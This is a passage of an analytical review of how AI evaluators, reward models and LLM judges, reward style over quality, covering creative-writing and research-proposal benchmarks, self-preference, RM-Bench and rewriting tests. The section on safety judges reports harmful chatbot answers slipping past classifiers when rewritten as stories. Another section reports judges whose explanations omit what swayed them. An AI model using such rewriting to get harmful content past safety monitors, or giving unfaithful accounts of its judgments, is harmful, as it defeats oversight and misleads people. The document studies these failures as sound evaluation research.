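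Some evaluators did worse than guessing. OpenAI's o3, prompted as a judge, chose the preferred text in only 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs, with a margin of error of about 4 points. It may have based its choices on a quality that the annotators did not value. Alternatively, o3 may tend to choose the text in one position, which would lower its score if the preferred text was usually in the other. Ying and colleagues do not report how they ordered the texts.

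The pairs were not closely matched for length either. Preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840, although a few very long texts account for much of that difference (the medians were 962 and 792). An evaluator that favoured longer texts would have scored higher as a result, so some of the 81.8% might reflect length. The numeric models did badly even though they could have used length as a clue.

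### Does written reasoning help?

Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative quality may require written reasoning. In their abstract they attribute the 81.8% to reasoning reward models as a group, but only one model scored that high, and in only one language. The six results for reasoning reward models average about 65%. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B also writes out its reasoning and is about the same size as the best model, yet it scored 25 points lower in English. The 14 language models they prompted as judges averaged 53.9%, and those built for reasoning did no better than the others.

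AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English accuracy, to the decimal, in seven of eight genres and the same overall average. Two different models would hardly ever match this closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving one out changes the numeric models' average only slightly, to 53.5%.

The paper also describes reward models as very unstable across genres, with accuracies from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of one-eleventh. The genre therefore seems to have only 11 pairs, with two correct choices at the low end and nine at the high end. With so many models and genres, some accuracies would be this extreme by chance. Chance seems a less likely explanation for the English scripts, where 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%. This suggests the judges shared a preference that the annotators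 lacked, though there were only about 23 pairs.

### What happens after training on stories

Training on the right kind of text seems to help considerably. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) paired stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. To make the labels more reliable, it dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar numbers of votes. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that it could not have won just by being online longer. Winners were longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so *LitBench* discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often.

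Reward models trained on 43,827 older pairs scored 78% on a test set of 2,480 newer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training, scored 73%, and small open models scored 56–60%. The margin of error is less than 2 points, so the trained models' 5-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be due to chance.

Written reasoning lowered accuracy when Fein and colleagues trained models to choose between two stories. Models trained to choose directly reached 78%, while those trained to explain the choice first, imitating explanations by GPT-4.1, reached 72%. This is evidence against the idea that judging creative writing requires written reasoning, but the explanations may have been poor, so it does not prove that reasoning always hurts.

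The researchers also tested the effect of their filtering. They trained a small reward model on 395,000 pairs without requiring the winner to be newer, and its accuracy levelled off at 65%. When they used more than a million pairs that met this requirement but were not balanced for length, accuracy levelled off at 70% and the model strongly favoured longer stories. Training on the filtered set gave higher accuracy than either, with far fewer pairs. Since the test set was the same each time, the training data must explain the difference.

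It is harder to explain why evaluators did better on LitBench than on WritingPreferenceBench. LitBench's upvotes combine the opinions of many readers, so they may be less noisy than the scores of three annotators, although Ying and colleagues object that votes also reflect popularity and timing. LitBench's stories, written by many people, may also vary more in quality than responses from language models. The two studies also used different evaluators. Running LitBench's reward models on WritingPreferenceBench would help separate these explanations, but Ying and colleagues did not include them among the 21 evaluators they tested.

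Fein and colleagues tested one of their reward models on machine-written stories. For each of 40 prompts, the model ranked 64 stories by OpenAI models. People then compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories, and generally preferred the one the model had ranked highest. But this is an easy test, because the best and worst of 64 stories should differ greatly in quality. Passing it does not show that the model can tell which of two good stories is better.

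### Judging arguments and judging proposals

Two tests from 2026 produced very different results even though both involve AI safety and often use the same models. The first, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), is about judging arguments. It contains 560 texts that take a position on topics such as decision theory, philosophy and risks from advanced AI, and 1,461 arguments against those positions (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Cooper rated nearly all the arguments and other researchers also rated some, for 2,140 ratings in total. Researchers have also used LMCA to train a judge.

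According to Epoch AI, a research group that publishes LMCA results, the raters' rubric has seven dimensions, including how correct an argument is, how strong it is and how central it is to the position it attacks. A model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. To estimate how noisy the ratings were, four to six people independently rated each of about 50 arguments, then spent seven or eight hours in total discussing them. Cooper and colleagues expect a model that rated as well as possible to score about 85.

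LMCA makes up 60% of an index that includes two other tests and on which random guessing scores 0. Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. The other tests can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least (73.6 − 40)/0.6 = 56 on LMCA. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.56 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 69% on randomly chosen arguments.

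Opus 5 scored 51% on TASTE, which uses proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these labels, or 83% counting only the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

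The 19 models tested on TASTE scored between 41% and 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top. The margin of error for each model is about ±10 points, so even Fable 5 might have been guessing. The scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of 5 points, which is what one would expect if all 19 models were guessing. In that case, the chance that at least one would reach 60% is about half. TASTE therefore can't show which of these models is best, although its results suggest that the models agree with the labels less often than researchers do.

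Newer models have not done noticeably better. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, released nine months later, scored 51%. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun of the test, found two newer models near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, only a score below about 40% would be clearly worse than guessing.

### Is TASTE unusually hard for models?

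The way Baig and colleagues chose the proposals may be part of the explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 80 for each research question, and language models helped cut these to three and select the best-written version of each. This selection may have removed weaknesses that a language model could easily detect. If so, the remaining pairs would be unusually close in the features that models detect, even if people saw large differences.

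One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels in *TASTE*, so a model could score badly just because its judgements differed, within reason, from that person's. A reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the models could not search the web. More time might have changed some labels, and web access might have helped models to recognise ideas that others had already published.

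The models also appear to have used the wrong criterion. Researchers and models received the same rubric, which said to judge each proposal on its merits and not on how well it answered the question that prompted it, but the models often didn't follow this instruction. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of pairs that answered different questions but only 31% of those that answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average accuracy of five models on same-question pairs rose by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, but 16 of the 19 models scored below 40% on them with the question visible, while researchers agreed with 82% of the labels.

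The same five models also seemed to weigh the proposals' merits differently from the researchers, giving little weight to something the researchers valued even though the models could apparently recognise it. When the models were asked separately which proposal was more novel, their answers correlated with the researchers' labels at 0.36 to 0.51 but had little connection with the models' own preferences. Those preferences followed the models' judgments of importance much more closely, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.83, but these judgments barely predicted the labels (0.07 to 0.23).

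This helps explain why a model might do well on LMCA and badly on TASTE. A rater can often find a flaw in an argument by reading it carefully, even if nobody knows whether the position it attacks is true. Choosing between research proposals also requires predicting experimental results and deciding which ones would matter. When Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements between the researchers, the most common cause was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23%). Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

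Models may still be good at other kinds of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments on a fixed problem, see the results and decide what to try next, while a separate program wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task, so it needed less than half the computing to reach the same score. This estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), but the score depends on the experiments' results, not on whether another researcher likes the plan.

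## Why do evaluators learn to reward style?

An evaluator can learn to reward style even when nothing has gone wrong in its training. If well-presented texts in the training data also tend to be better texts, rewarding good presentation makes the evaluator's scores more accurate. The scores become less accurate on texts where good presentation no longer goes with better quality.

### A worked example

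Suppose a school trains an evaluator to score the soundness of argument in essays. Each essay has a true quality q and a style s, which covers spelling and layout. Both have a variance of 1, and because strong students tend to be good at both, they have a correlation of 0.8. The evaluator sees style exactly, but its reading of the argument, x, equals q plus a random error with a variance of 1. It combines the two:

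score = a·x + b·s

Training picks the weights a and b that minimise the average squared difference between the score and q. At the minimum, the remaining error has no correlation with either input, which gives two equations:

2a + 0.8b = 1

0.8a + b = 0.8

The solution is a = 0.26 and b = 0.59, so the most accurate evaluator gives style more than twice the weight it gives its own reading of the argument, even though style is not part of the criterion. Style helps because it carries information about quality that the noisy reading misses.

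The table compares this evaluator with one that uses only x. It shows each evaluator's correlation with true quality and, in brackets, its pairwise accuracy assuming normal distributions.

| Correlation of style with quality in the new texts | Evaluator that uses style | Evaluator that ignores style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.86 (83%) | 0.71 (75%) |
| 0 | 0.38 (62%) | 0.71 (75%) |
| −0.8 | −0.42 (36%) | 0.71 (75%) |

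A developer who tests both evaluators on more essays from the same school will choose the one that uses style, even though it transfers worse. Collecting more training essays from that school would not help, because the weights are already the best possible for it. The overfitting in Singh and colleagues' experiment is a different problem, because those judges did worse even on new problems from the same source.

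Using style is still reasonable in many domains. In this example, it helps wherever the correlation between style and quality is above about 0.52.

The weight on style also depends on how accurately the evaluator reads the argument. If the variance of its reading error falls from 1 to 0.1, the best weights become 0.78 on the argument and 0.17 on style. Where style and quality are unrelated, this evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.93 with quality, almost as high as the 0.95 they would have if it ignored style. Evaluators are therefore likely to rely on style most when the content is hard to judge.

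### Human tastes

Style and preference are correlated in real training data partly because people like certain styles. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research on public preference datasets, in which people preferred the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs. Although this imbalance was mild, reward models trained on such data learned a strong link between length and score.

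*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork dataset, which many open reward models train on. When only one answer in a pair used a structured format such as a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

These preferences may be reasonable, since longer answers often contain more information and a list can make instructions easier to follow. To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote each new version to remove the feature, so both texts in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

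The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked lists about as much, so here the models had learned a real human preference. But on jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in more than half of the pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for a reward model.

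When two texts have the same content, even a tiny weight on a style feature can decide the outcome, so a high win rate in a test like this does not mean that the evaluator gives the feature much weight. In the worked example, an evaluator with a style weight of 0.01 would choose the better-presented of two equally sound essays every time, as long as it scored both arguments equally. A better test of the weight is whether style can outweigh a real difference in quality.

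### Data written by a few models

The models that write the answers can also create a link between style and preference. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who build tests for reward models often save money by taking the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Any stylistic habit of the strong model then predicts which answer is correct.

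*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in the maths questions of the RewardBench benchmark, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected answer puts it under a heading. An evaluator could use this difference to choose correctly without checking the maths. An evaluator trained on data with the same pattern would learn to look for the box.

Judges that write out their reasoning may learn such shortcuts too. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) argues that when training rewards only correct verdicts, a judge learns to predict them from length and formatting, then invents a plausible rubric to justify its choice.

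### Text that judges find predictable

Language models may also favour text that they find predictable, even without any training as evaluators. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th one based on those before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values mean more predictable text.

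*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) compared GPT-4's marks with experts' marks for the same summaries. The summaries GPT-4 gave top marks had lower perplexity, on average, than those the experts gave top marks. GPT-4 also tended to give lower marks when the original article was less predictable, but the experts did not. An unfamiliar subject might therefore lower an LLM judge's marks even if the writing is just as good.

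*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) suggests that this preference for predictable text explains why some judges favour their own answers. The study used 33,000 conversations where people had compared answers from two chatbots. GPT-4 chose the same answer as people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

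The researchers could measure perplexity for six of the open models. Four of these favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the models had written the answers themselves. Some later Llama models showed a similar tendency. But perplexity figures were not available for GPT-4, which favoured its own answers the most, so predictability remains untested as an explanation for GPT-4's preference.

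Much apparent self-preference may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better.

Some self-preference also has little to do with style. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether code would pass tests whose results were already known. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as a pass when it had written the code as when an unrelated model had. For the other 11 judges, this ratio ranged from 0.8 to 6. A likely reason is that a model that misinterprets a problem when writing code will misinterpret it again when judging the code.

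### RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh correctness. It has about 1,300 questions on general knowledge, maths, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, including the incorrect ones, so an evaluator can't succeed by recognising the stronger model.

One reward model scored answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to the correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

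Each answer has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the same style in normal ones, and the less elaborate style in hard ones. An evaluator that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

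The first three rows of the table come from Liu and colleagues' original study, and the rest come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a newer family of reward models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
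| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

Of the 20 models with the highest overall scores in 2024, 13 scored below 50% on the hard comparisons. This matches the last row of the worked example, where style and quality conflict. SOLAR did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so it apparently preferred plainer answers.

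RM-Mistral-7B tends to reward elaborate answers, which hurt its performance on RM-Bench but may have helped it on the English creative writing in WritingPreferenceBench. The preferred texts there tended to be longer, and the model scored highest among the numeric reward models.

The scores also support the prediction that evaluators rely on style most when the content is hard for them to judge. The older Skywork model scored only 28.4% on hard maths comparisons and 30.7% on hard code comparisons, the two subjects in which it was least accurate overall. In the newer family, the 0.6B and 8B Qwen3 models are easier to compare because they trained on the same 26 million preference pairs. The larger model scored only 1.6 points higher on easy comparisons but 15.3 points higher on hard ones, probably because it was better at telling which answer was correct and so relied less on style.

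The best reward models are now much less sensitive to style than those of 2024. The 40M version in the table scores 96.0% overall, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for a judge that reasons before deciding. Chen and colleagues describe their 76.1% as state of the art, but they leave the newer Skywork models out of their comparison.

Many other models remain sensitive to style. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on the older Skywork data in 2026 scored 87.6% on easy comparisons and 42.4% on hard ones. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 45–60% on hard comparisons for five open reward models. It also introduces a test built from real votes on chatbot answers, using pairs in which style conflicted with what people preferred. Four of the five models chose the preferred answer in only 20–36% of these pairs.

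Scores from different papers are not always comparable. InternLM2-20B, for example, scored 50.7% on hard comparisons in the original study and 62.8% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

The versions of each answer also differ in more than style. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, which shortened the correct answers to general knowledge questions from an average of 351 tokens (words or word pieces) to 40. Some people might prefer a detailed answer with one mistake to a single correct sentence, although a reward model that did so would still fail on correctness. Removing the formatting also seems to have removed content, since the correct safety answers shrank from 385 tokens to 172, more than deleting the formatting marks should save.

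### A conflicting result on length

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no preference for longer answers in 21 judges, including several released in 2026. On MT-Bench, the collection of chatbot answers used to validate early judges, the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge.

This does not rule out an effect of length, because the answers also differed in content. A judge might prefer longer answers but still choose a shorter one when it is clearly better. The figures are also surprisingly uniform, since with 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of debiasing strategies, also used MT-Bench and found that style affected five judges far more than the order of the answers did.

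### Safety judges and storytelling

Style can also affect judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. They told the model to keep the original meaning, information and keywords.

People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases for every style. This makes the experiment stronger than most rewriting tests, because it shows that rewriting rarely changed the correct verdict.

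| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | As a list | As news | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench judge missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers when they were written as stories than in their original form, and WildGuard missed five more. The first change is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few answers, the second could be.

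The stories mainly made three of the judges more lenient. The HarmBench judge missed more harmful answers, but it also flagged fewer safe ones (14% instead of 22%), so its accuracy fell by only 8 points. LLaMA Guard 3 became slightly stricter, flagging 18% of safe answers instead of 12%. Lists had little effect on any judge. Style can therefore shift a judge's threshold in either direction, and a judge that handles one change of style well may not handle another.

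The human check was limited because people only labelled each answer as harmful or safe, so a story could have been less harmful than the original and still have kept its label. A judge near its threshold might have been responding to that difference.

### Influences that judges do not mention

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's explanation of its verdict reveals the shortcuts it used. The researchers attached false labels to texts without changing the texts, for example labelling one story as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often the judge chose a story when it had the favoured label.

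They tested six models on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. The table shows the results for stories. "Shift" is the change in percentage points, and "mentioned" is the share of explanations that referred to the label.

| Judge | Shift towards "2025" | Mentioned | Shift towards "educated author" | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
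| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels for the author's gender or ethnicity had little effect. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that labels matter more for stories than for factual answers, but with date labels, at least five of the six judges shifted more on the factual questions.

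Judges mentioned the labels more often when explaining their verdicts on factual questions. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of these explanations, but the date still shifted its verdicts by 32 points.

These labels describe the author or date and don't change the wording, so they are not style. Some might be useful evidence if they were true, since a factual answer from 1950 could well be out of date. The judges' failure to mention the labels is also partly a result of the prompt, which asked only for a brief explanation. Still, a judge's explanation is not a reliable guide to what influenced its judgment. If judges can leave out a label printed next to the text, they can presumably also leave out the effect of headings or sentence length.

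### From changed verdicts to lost accuracy

Experiments like RM-Bench and *Know Thy Judge* show that style can change an evaluator's verdicts, but not that it causes accuracy to fall between domains. Style could explain that fall only if the link between style and quality also differed enough between the domains.

The HarmBench judge missed 12% of harmful answers in their original form and 36% of the same answers rewritten as stories. If a tenth of the harmful answers in a new domain were stories and the mix was otherwise the same, the judge would miss about 14% of harmful answers there. A much larger rise would need another explanation.

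Accuracy can also fall when the link between style and quality stays the same. Suppose the school in the worked example sets a technical topic that is harder to evaluate, and the variance of the reading error rises from 1 to 4. The correlation with true quality falls from 0.86 to 0.76 for the evaluator that uses style, and from 0.71 to 0.45 for the one that ignores it. Relying on style made the loss smaller on this topic, so it would be a mistake to blame style for the drop, even though the evaluator that uses it would fail a rewriting test.

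## When an evaluator fails on unfamiliar text, is style the cause?

Blaming style for an evaluator's failure on unfamiliar text involves three claims: the new texts are written differently from those used to train or validate the evaluator, the evaluator responds to that difference, and its accuracy would return if only that difference were removed. Experiments on style support the second claim for many evaluators, but the third does not follow from the second. For example, an evaluator may lower an essay's score because of its spelling and also assess its argument incorrectly. Correcting the spelling would then change the score, but the score would still be wrong.

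### How a rewriting test works

Experimenters can test the third claim by rewriting texts from the new domain in a familiar style, keeping the content the same, and running the evaluator again. If accuracy returns to its usual level, style probably caused the drop, but if accuracy barely changes, the cause is probably something else. Both conclusions assume that the rewriter, usually a language model, changed the style and nothing else.

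Rewriters tend to tidy up text beyond the requested change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant, and GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example, a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

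Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, but the typos did not return, and the reward model still gave it −5.6. For a text that originally had the feature, the estimate is:

effect of the feature = R(rewrite of the rewrite) − R(rewrite)

R is the reward model's score, so the effect here is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The tidying cancels out because the rewriter produced both texts. This works only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of incidental change in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally with and without the feature.

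Rewriting twice can show whether style affects a score, but not whether the score is right. If the rewriter corrects a student's algebra, a judge that rightly gives the corrected answer more marks will look too lenient, because the human grade was for the original. People therefore have to relabel the rewritten texts, as they did in Eiras and colleagues' experiment with safety judges.

Rewriters can also add errors. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student argued that America was not ready for the cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense. An evaluator of soundness should score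 the edited essay lower, but an experimenter who assumed that only the grammar had changed would wrongly conclude that the evaluator was reacting to grammar.

A rewrite can also leave too much of the old style intact. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. The classifiers were right about 97% of the time on the original texts, 91.4% after another model paraphrased them, and 58.1% after it summarised them. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some of the surviving clues concern content, such as how much detail a chatbot gives, and an evaluator may not use the clues that a purpose-built classifier finds. Still, if paraphrasing fails to restore an evaluator's accuracy, the evaluator may be reacting to stylistic habits that the paraphrase preserved.

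Light and thorough rewriting can have opposite effects. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested five judges that each chose between their own wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question and another model's correct one. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to choose it. The same edits had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, so damage to quality was not the main reason.

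Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. They suggest that once the answers no longer differed in style, judges chose the one they agreed with. Alternatively, a judge that had misread the passage may have introduced errors into the correct answer while paraphrasing it. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a third model rewrote both answers in the same new style, which reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

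### Judges on students' maths answers

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a large fall in accuracy and tried to reverse it by rewriting. They collected 224 exam answers from high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. For comparison, they had seven fairly small language models act as students and write 224 answers to the same problems. Experts graded both sets, which had a similar mix of low, medium and high marks.

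Four judges received each problem with a reference solution, a step-by-step rubric and the answer to grade. In the table, "badly graded" means at least two points away from the expert's grade.

| Judge | Mean squared error, machine answers | Mean squared error, student answers | Exact match, machine | Exact match, student | Badly graded, machine | Badly graded, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
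| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four did worse on the students' answers, although DeepSeek was nearly as inaccurate on the machine-written ones. Ambiguous grading does not explain these errors. When a second person graded 50 of the student answers, the two human grades were identical 82% of the time and never differed by two points or more. Their mean squared difference was only 0.18.

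### How varied and predictable are the errors?

Mao and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing the passages where answers lost marks, 278 by students and 328 by models. They turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The models' errors were closer to their nearest neighbours, at an average distance of 0.114, compared with 0.176 for the students' errors. The models' errors also formed tighter, better separated clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.52 compared with 0.33 for students. This score is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones.

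The study's design made some of this difference likely. Sixteen different students answered each problem, while the seven models each answered it two or three times, often with settings that allow little variation. When the researchers removed the three Qwen models' answers, the gap in nearest-neighbour distance shrank from 35% to 15%, although part of that drop may come from having fewer passages.

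They also measured how well a language model could predict each step of a faulty passage. The model, Qwen3-8B, read the steps so far and gave a probability to every token that might come next. The score for a step was:

LL = the highest probability given to any token that appears in the actual next step

The highest LL in each passage averaged 0.110 for students and 0.327 for models. The students' steps were also harder to predict as measured by perplexity, the more usual measure, which was 90 for students and 17 for models.

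Mao and colleagues suggest that judges perform poorly because students' reasoning is unfamiliar. But LL depends on wording as well as reasoning. If the model assigns a high probability to the word "therefore", a next step that contains it will tend to get a higher score, whether or not its mathematics is correct.

Rewriting the students' steps in a standard style made them even less predictable. The average LL fell from 0.110 to 0.060, and perplexity rose from 90 to 261. If the rewriting changed only the wording, wording strongly affects both measures, so they cannot isolate unfamiliar reasoning. If it also changed the reasoning, it was not a sound test of style. The paper does not report whether judges misgraded the less predictable student answers more often, which would be a more direct check.

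### Rewriting the badly graded answers

The rewriting test used 72 student answers that Gemini 3 Pro had graded badly. The rewriter saw each answer without the problem and was told to standardise the notation, label the steps and use formal wording, while keeping every mistake and omission. Afterwards, 64 of the 72 (88.9%) were still badly graded, and only two received exactly the expert's grade. Mao and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the students' reasoning and not merely in how they present it.

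Gemini gave bad grades to 28.7% of student answers and 12.8% of machine-written ones, so closing the gap would require correcting about 55% of the bad grades on student answers. Rewriting corrected 11%, about a fifth of what was needed. With only 72 answers, the 95% interval for that 11% runs from about 6% to 20%, so rewriting might have closed anywhere from a tenth to over a third of the gap.

Some of that improvement is probably due to chance. The researchers chose these answers because Gemini had graded them badly, and a judge's scores usually vary a little between runs. Regrading the unchanged answers would probably have brought some of them within two points too, but the study did not include this control. The main run also produced only 64 badly graded answers, so at least eight of the 72 must have come from a source the paper does not identify.

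On the other hand, the test could have missed a real effect of style. An answer still counts as badly graded even if rewriting shrinks Gemini's error from nine points to two. The paper also doesn't mention a human check of the rewritten answers. Gemini's scores were often too high already, so if the rewriter repaired a mistake, Gemini's score would move further from the expert's. That could hide an improvement due to style. Rewriting also made the students' steps less predictable, so it may not have made them resemble the machine-written answers.

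The students' answers had also lost much of their style before the first grading. The students wrote by hand, software transcribed their work and translated it into English, and language models corrected the result. The later rewriting could therefore test only the effect of the stylistic differences that remained. The transcription may also have introduced errors, though the researchers checked it against the scans and discarded answers where mistakes might affect the grade.

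Finally, the test used only 14 problems. If Gemini misread one rubric, it could misgrade all 16 answers to that problem, so the 224 answers provide less evidence than 224 independent answers would. A stronger test would use more problems, rewrite both sets of answers in full, grade the originals twice as a control, and have experts grade the rewritten versions.

### A different marking standard

The badly graded answers suggest another explanation. Mao and colleagues reviewed the 64 from the main run and sorted them by the reason for the disagreement. In 26, the dispute was over how many marks to deduct for a calculation or copying mistake. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation.

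One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini marked this as a major error but gave credit for later work that depended on it. It awarded 11 marks out of 14, and the expert awarded 2. Another student found the correct area of a triangle without showing the algebra for the side lengths. Gemini treated the missing algebra as done and gave full marks, while the expert gave 9 out of 14.

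So Gemini sometimes noticed the problem but disagreed about how heavily to penalize it. This may be partly because its instructions were to focus on mathematical understanding rather than formatting and to credit correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better. The models that wrote the comparison answers had been instructed to show all necessary calculations, so leniency about skipped steps would seldom have mattered for those answers. If this explanation is right, Gemini gave too little weight to how students presented their work, which is almost the opposite of judging style instead of quality.

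Even a modest difference in standards could produce the whole gap, because mean squared error includes any consistent leniency:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

If Gemini scored student answers 1.3 points too high on average but had no such bias on machine-written ones, and its errors varied equally in both sets, its mean squared error would rise from 1.24 on the machine-written answers to about 2.96 on the student answers. The paper reports neither the average error nor a measure of ranking, so Gemini may still have ranked the students fairly well.

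The prompting experiments give mixed support to this explanation. Telling Gemini to interpret unclear work charitably raised the share of badly graded student answers from 28.7% to 33.9%, as one would expect if it was already too lenient. But telling it to first verify every step also raised the share, to 34.8%, which leniency does not obviously explain. Showing it one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer to the same problem barely helped, with exact match at 38.3%. Two examples may be too few to teach a judge how many points to deduct for each kind of mistake.

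### Missing knowledge

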